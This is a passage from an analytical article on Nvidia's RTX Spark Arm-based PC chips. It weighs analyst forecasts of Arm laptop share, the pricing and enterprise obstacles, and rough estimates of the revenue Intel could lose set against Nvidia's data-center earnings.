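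Intel and AMD would still supply the processors for nearly two-thirds of all laptops in 2029. The 11.5 percent covers Qualcomm as well as Nvidia, so it is an upper limit on RTX Spark's share rather than a forecast of it.

The figure for 2026 already looks hard to reach. Two extra percentage points would mean millions of laptops, and Nvidia's partners had only the last 11 weeks of the year to sell theirs, so nearly all the growth would have to come from Qualcomm.

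Counterpoint Research's *Dawn of the Local AI Inference Machine* (2026), published on June 11, gives a similar total, with Arm at 33 percent of laptops by 2030. But it forecasts that Apple and Qualcomm will drive most of that growth, and says only that Nvidia could speed it up. Both forecasts came out four months before the retail prices and before anyone could test a finished laptop.

### Why it may remain a niche

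IDC's Tom Mainelli was more cautious from the start. In *NVIDIA and Microsoft Are Betting the Future of the PC Is Agents* (2026), published on June 3, Mainelli expected the most expensive versions to sell mostly to developers and creative professionals who already knew why they wanted to run models locally, and wrote that "everyone else is further out". The expensive creator laptops that the PC makers launched fit that forecast.

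Mainelli argued that a PC like RTX Spark would be far more useful if one subscription covered a local model for simple jobs and a cloud model for hard ones. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which make the best AI models, run them in their own data centers and charge for access, and none of the three sold such a subscription in June. Without one, owners have to rely on open models for local work, and Mainelli expected those to stay behind the best cloud models.

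Business buyers are another obstacle for Nvidia. A company that buys thousands of PCs has to test them with its own programs, security software and printers, and one missing Arm driver can rule out a model. Staying with Intel or AMD avoids that work. Mainelli thought the new limits on agents in Windows addressed a real concern of IT departments, but they were unproven, and companies can get them on x86 PCs too.

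An analyst quoted by longform.social suggested watching how PC makers use RTX Spark. If they adopt it widely in their business ranges, it is becoming a real product category for companies. If they keep it in a few creator laptops and developer desktops, it is closer to a specialized workstation.

The objection with the best evidence is price. The June forecast of $1,799 attributed to Morgan Stanley was for laptops with the smaller N1. A laptop at that price could have competed with many ordinary premium models, but PC makers launched only N1X laptops, at $2,599 and up. Nvidia can't easily move into cheaper laptops while memory is this expensive and the N1 has no announced price or release date.

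### How much Intel could lose

RTX Spark would have to sell very well before Intel noticed it. One percent of the PCs in IDC's third-quarter count is about 627,000 machines. At the lowest launch price, buyers would have to spend $1.6 billion on RTX Spark every quarter to reach that share.

Intel's average income per PC processor is roughly:

$8.1 billion ÷ (60.8 million processors × 69.7 percent) ≈ $190

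The division's revenue includes some other products, and the share is from the quarter before, so the real average is probably somewhat different. A powerful laptop needs a better processor than average. Suppose that every RTX Spark buyer would otherwise have bought an Intel machine with a $400 processor:

627,000 × $400 ≈ $250 million, or 3 percent of Intel's PC revenue for the quarter

Intel's loss of profit could be greater, because expensive processors usually have higher margins, but in practice AMD and Apple would lose some of those sales instead. At 1 percent of the market, RTX Spark would be a nuisance to Intel, while the weak PC market had already cut Intel's revenue by 5 percent in a year. At 5 percent of the market, the same calculation gives a loss of about 15 percent, which would be serious. But Nvidia would need to sell more than 3 million machines a quarter to reach that share,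 which seems impossible at today's prices.

### A small business for Nvidia

PCs matter much less to Nvidia than to Intel. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, a year before the RTX Spark launch, data centers brought in $51.2 billion of Nvidia's $57 billion in revenue, and gaming brought in $4.3 billion. The quarter that ended in October 2026 closed only days after the first laptops went on sale, so even Nvidia's newest results can provide little evidence of demand.

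If Nvidia sold a million RTX Spark chips in a year at $600 each, an invented price, it would earn $600 million. Its data center business brought in about as much in a single day in autumn 2025:

$51.2 billion ÷ 91 days ≈ $560 million per day

Unlike Intel and AMD, Nvidia can therefore afford to sell few PCs for years while developers adapt their programs, and to pay for several generations of chips before the business makes money. Even a PC chip that earns little can bring in new CUDA users.

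But Nvidia could easily lose interest in PCs. RTX Spark needs advanced production capacity at TSMC and the same type of memory as Nvidia's server processors, which earn far more. Nvidia has left this market before, when Windows RT failed and Tegra chips disappeared from Windows devices. Intel and AMD depend too much on PCs to leave.
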